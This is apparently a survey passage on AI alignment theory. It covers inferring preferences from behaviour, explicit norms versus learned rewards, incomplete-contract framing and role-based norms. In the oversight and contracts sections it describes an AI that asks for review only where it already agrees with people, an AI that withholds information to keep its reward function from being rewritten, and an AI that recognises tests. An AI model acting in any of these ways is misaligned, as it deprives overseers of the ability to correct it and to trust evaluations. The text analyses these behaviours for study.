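
Inferring a person's objective from behaviour requires a model of the mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a robot could also learn that model from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a "planner" that turns it into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They even assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation.

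Suppose someone always orders tea. Several pairs fit:

- The person likes tea and chooses well.
- The person hates tea and always picks whatever they like least.
- The person has no preferences and orders tea regardless.
- The person values each thing they do for its own sake, with no further aim.

All four predict the same orders forever, so watching for longer won't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

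If a robot can't rule any of them out, and each of two drinks can be worth anything from −1 to 1, serving tea may lose as much as 2 compared with serving the other drink. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller one. This is an instance of a general result they cite, that every policy risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't help. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program for the tea-hater is the program for the tea-lover with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally long. The last two pairs are also simple, because one can write them down directly from the behaviour.

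They also argue, but don't prove, that any realistic account of a person is longer than these. It would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account is short.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply is that people often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. They must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and designers can build such assumptions into robots. The robots in earlier sections already assume that people are roughly rational. Hong and colleagues prove that small errors in the model of the person lead to small errors in the inferred reward. This is only partly reassuring, because measuring the model's error requires knowing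 the person's true objective, so behaviour alone can't confirm that the error is small. The shared assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently.

With a highly capable system, people also have to judge the machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. Someone who may veto every plan but can't tell a good plan from a bad one has only formal authority.

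Under these models, a system's willingness to ask for human input could be evidence of its alignment, because a misaligned system loses more from being corrected. But a system could ask only about decisions on which it already agrees with people. If it disagrees on 10 of 100 decisions and asks about the other 90, it looks very cooperative and gives up nothing.

A reviewer who chose 20 of the 100 decisions at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the 10 bad ones. If the reviewer recognises only one bad decision in five, the chance of catching any falls to about a third. Random review stops the system from choosing which decisions people see, but how much it helps still depends on how well they understand those decisions.

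### Written norms or learned judgement?

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, conclude that a system needs explicit norms because learned rewards can't make it accountable. People judge an action by the agent's intentions and reasons, the norms that apply and what the agent would have done otherwise. A robot that learned to queue by watching people can report what queuing looks like, but not that it is waiting for a ticket or that pushing in would be wrong.

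They add two technical objections. The first is that a robot can learn bad behaviour from the agents it watches. An agent can buy a trinket worth $60 to it for $30, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so an agent that maximises reward steals whenever that chance is below 30%. A robot that learns by watching such agents will learn to steal.

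The second objection concerns norms about sequences. A robot might have to go from the kitchen through a corridor to the dining room, then back through the corridor to the kitchen. If the state records only its location, any reward function has a best policy that always takes the same action in the corridor, and that action is wrong half the time. The designer can add the room the robot came from to the state, but then the designer, not the learning method, has decided which part of the past matters. This objection has less force against a language model, whose input includes a record of what it has done so far.

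In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little restate the case for explicit norms and test it in a simulated supermarket. Their learner watches other shoppers. If they all do the same thing in a situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If they differ, it treats their actions as permitted and all others as forbidden. After 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, it had found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 locations that mattered. It could then do the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts. On the full shopping trip, an ordinary learner sometimes broke more than 50 norms per attempt early in training.

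The speed is impressive, but most of these obligations are not norms. For example, shops don't require customers to turn left at a particular tile. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one, so an explanation that cites the obligation would be explicit but misleading.

A second method learns more general obligations, to take a basket, collect items, pay and leave. But it learned them from demonstrators that were themselves programs, trained to avoid violations by penalties that hand-written norm monitors triggered. If some demonstrators had been shoplifters, the method would have learned that stealing is permitted. It also assumes that actions always have their intended effect, and what it learns doesn't transfer easily to a shop with a different layout.

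Others doubt that anyone can write down enough rules. According to Arnold and colleagues, Russell and his co-authors favoured inverse reinforcement learning partly because explicit rules seemed too rigid to apply across many domains. Sifakis describes a newer, stronger version of this view, that a large enough model trained on enough data will develop common sense by itself. He rejects this as a technically unfounded gamble and prefers to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

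The expectation has some basis, because written exceptions cover only the cases people anticipated. Scheutz and Little's experiment can't settle the question for highly capable AI, because it compared their approach only with a basic reinforcement learner and one inverse reinforcement learning method, both of which learned from scratch.

The approaches based on learned preferences and explicit norms are closer than they may seem. Arnold and colleagues accept that hard-coding morality is intractable and want systems that learn norms but store them explicitly. *Extended Norms* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2022) suggests that neither learned preferences nor explicit norms may be enough for robots that work with people. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz) proposes combining common-sense inference with learning from data. Some researchers now build norms into the learning process.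 *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (AIhub, 2025) describes one such method, which treats each norm as a separate objective.

A system could also make a decision using learned judgement and then explain it using explicit norms. An investigator would need evidence that the norms guided the decision, which brings back the problem of interpreting the agent.

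### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the fact that no objective is complete, just as no employment contract covers every situation. Nobody can think of every situation, writing them all down is expensive, and a court can't check some of the relevant facts. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a wrong reward function as normal rather than an accident.

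Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker paid for every box carried across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The contract has implied terms, which come from law, custom, reputation and the worker's own sense of shame. A robot with only the explicit terms as its reward function knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

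They consider programming a community's norms into the robot as impossible as writing a complete contract, so the robot would need a way to work out what the surrounding community would say about each case. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase hardly matters, unless the patients believe that it will anger the gods and slow their recovery.

This fits the norm models well, since an institution can keep filling gaps after the designers have finished. The weak point is motivation. The worker avoids breaking the vase partly for fear of losing money, a job or a good reputation, but a robot might predict a court's verdict perfectly and have no reason to care about it.

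Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also argue that a powerful system may withhold information to keep its current reward function if it expects people to rewrite that function once they know more. Institutions would then be unable to fill some gaps, because they wouldn't know the gaps existed. Later work, such as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which cites their paper, continues the idea of aligning institutions along with machines.

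### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than match a person's preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant. On this view, people's ratings of a model's answers are evidence of those standards, so developers who train on them are not recovering a rater's underlying reward function.

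In the search mission, for example, a robot adviser could have a duty to report the chance of a threat accurately, whatever the player's weights. A robot that follows this rule could be honest without first solving Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It would also not be allowed to win trust with agreeable advice.

The robot can't tell from the rule whether to recommend the vehicle, though, because that still depends on how the player weighs health against time. Somebody also has to decide what a good adviser does, and people who disagree about values will probably disagree about roles. A highly capable system may hold several roles with conflicting standards at once, such as assistant to one person and negotiator with another.

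### What carries over to more capable systems

Rules for populations of agents depend least on understanding the agents themselves. Montes and Sierra work on norms because a platform's host can't inspect the programs that use it, and this applies even more to large neural networks. Zeng and colleagues argue similarly that aligning groups of language-model agents becomes an organisational problem of how the agents develop shared norms and coordinate. One of their examples is a set of traffic agents that favours efficiency over fairness. A city could compare rules for such agents by measuring waiting times in each district, without knowing how the agents work.

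However, the simulated agents would have to be as inventive as the real ones. Montes and Sierra's best tax codes were never tested against agents trying to get around them. A more demanding search would reward some agents for getting around each candidate code and score the code by the outcome.

Trade-offs can remain traceable if a language model only proposes plans and estimates their effects, and a published formula determines the final choice. But whoever supplies the estimates can steer the result. In the meal example, a small change to one label changed which option won.

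Explicit aggregation doesn't depend on the agent's abilities, because it concerns what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that economists have found no coherent way to combine individual preferences without a collective judgement about which values to pursue. Any system that serves many people will therefore be misaligned with some of them. If its developer publishes how it combines preferences, including settings such as the parameter p that Lera-Leri and colleagues vary, these people can at least see how the method outweighed their views and argue for a different one.

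Tests of objectives remain useful for rejecting systems, provided the questions are right. A system that prefers the dangerous option in a clear case can be rejected without further analysis. Passing is much weaker evidence about a system that can recognise a test.
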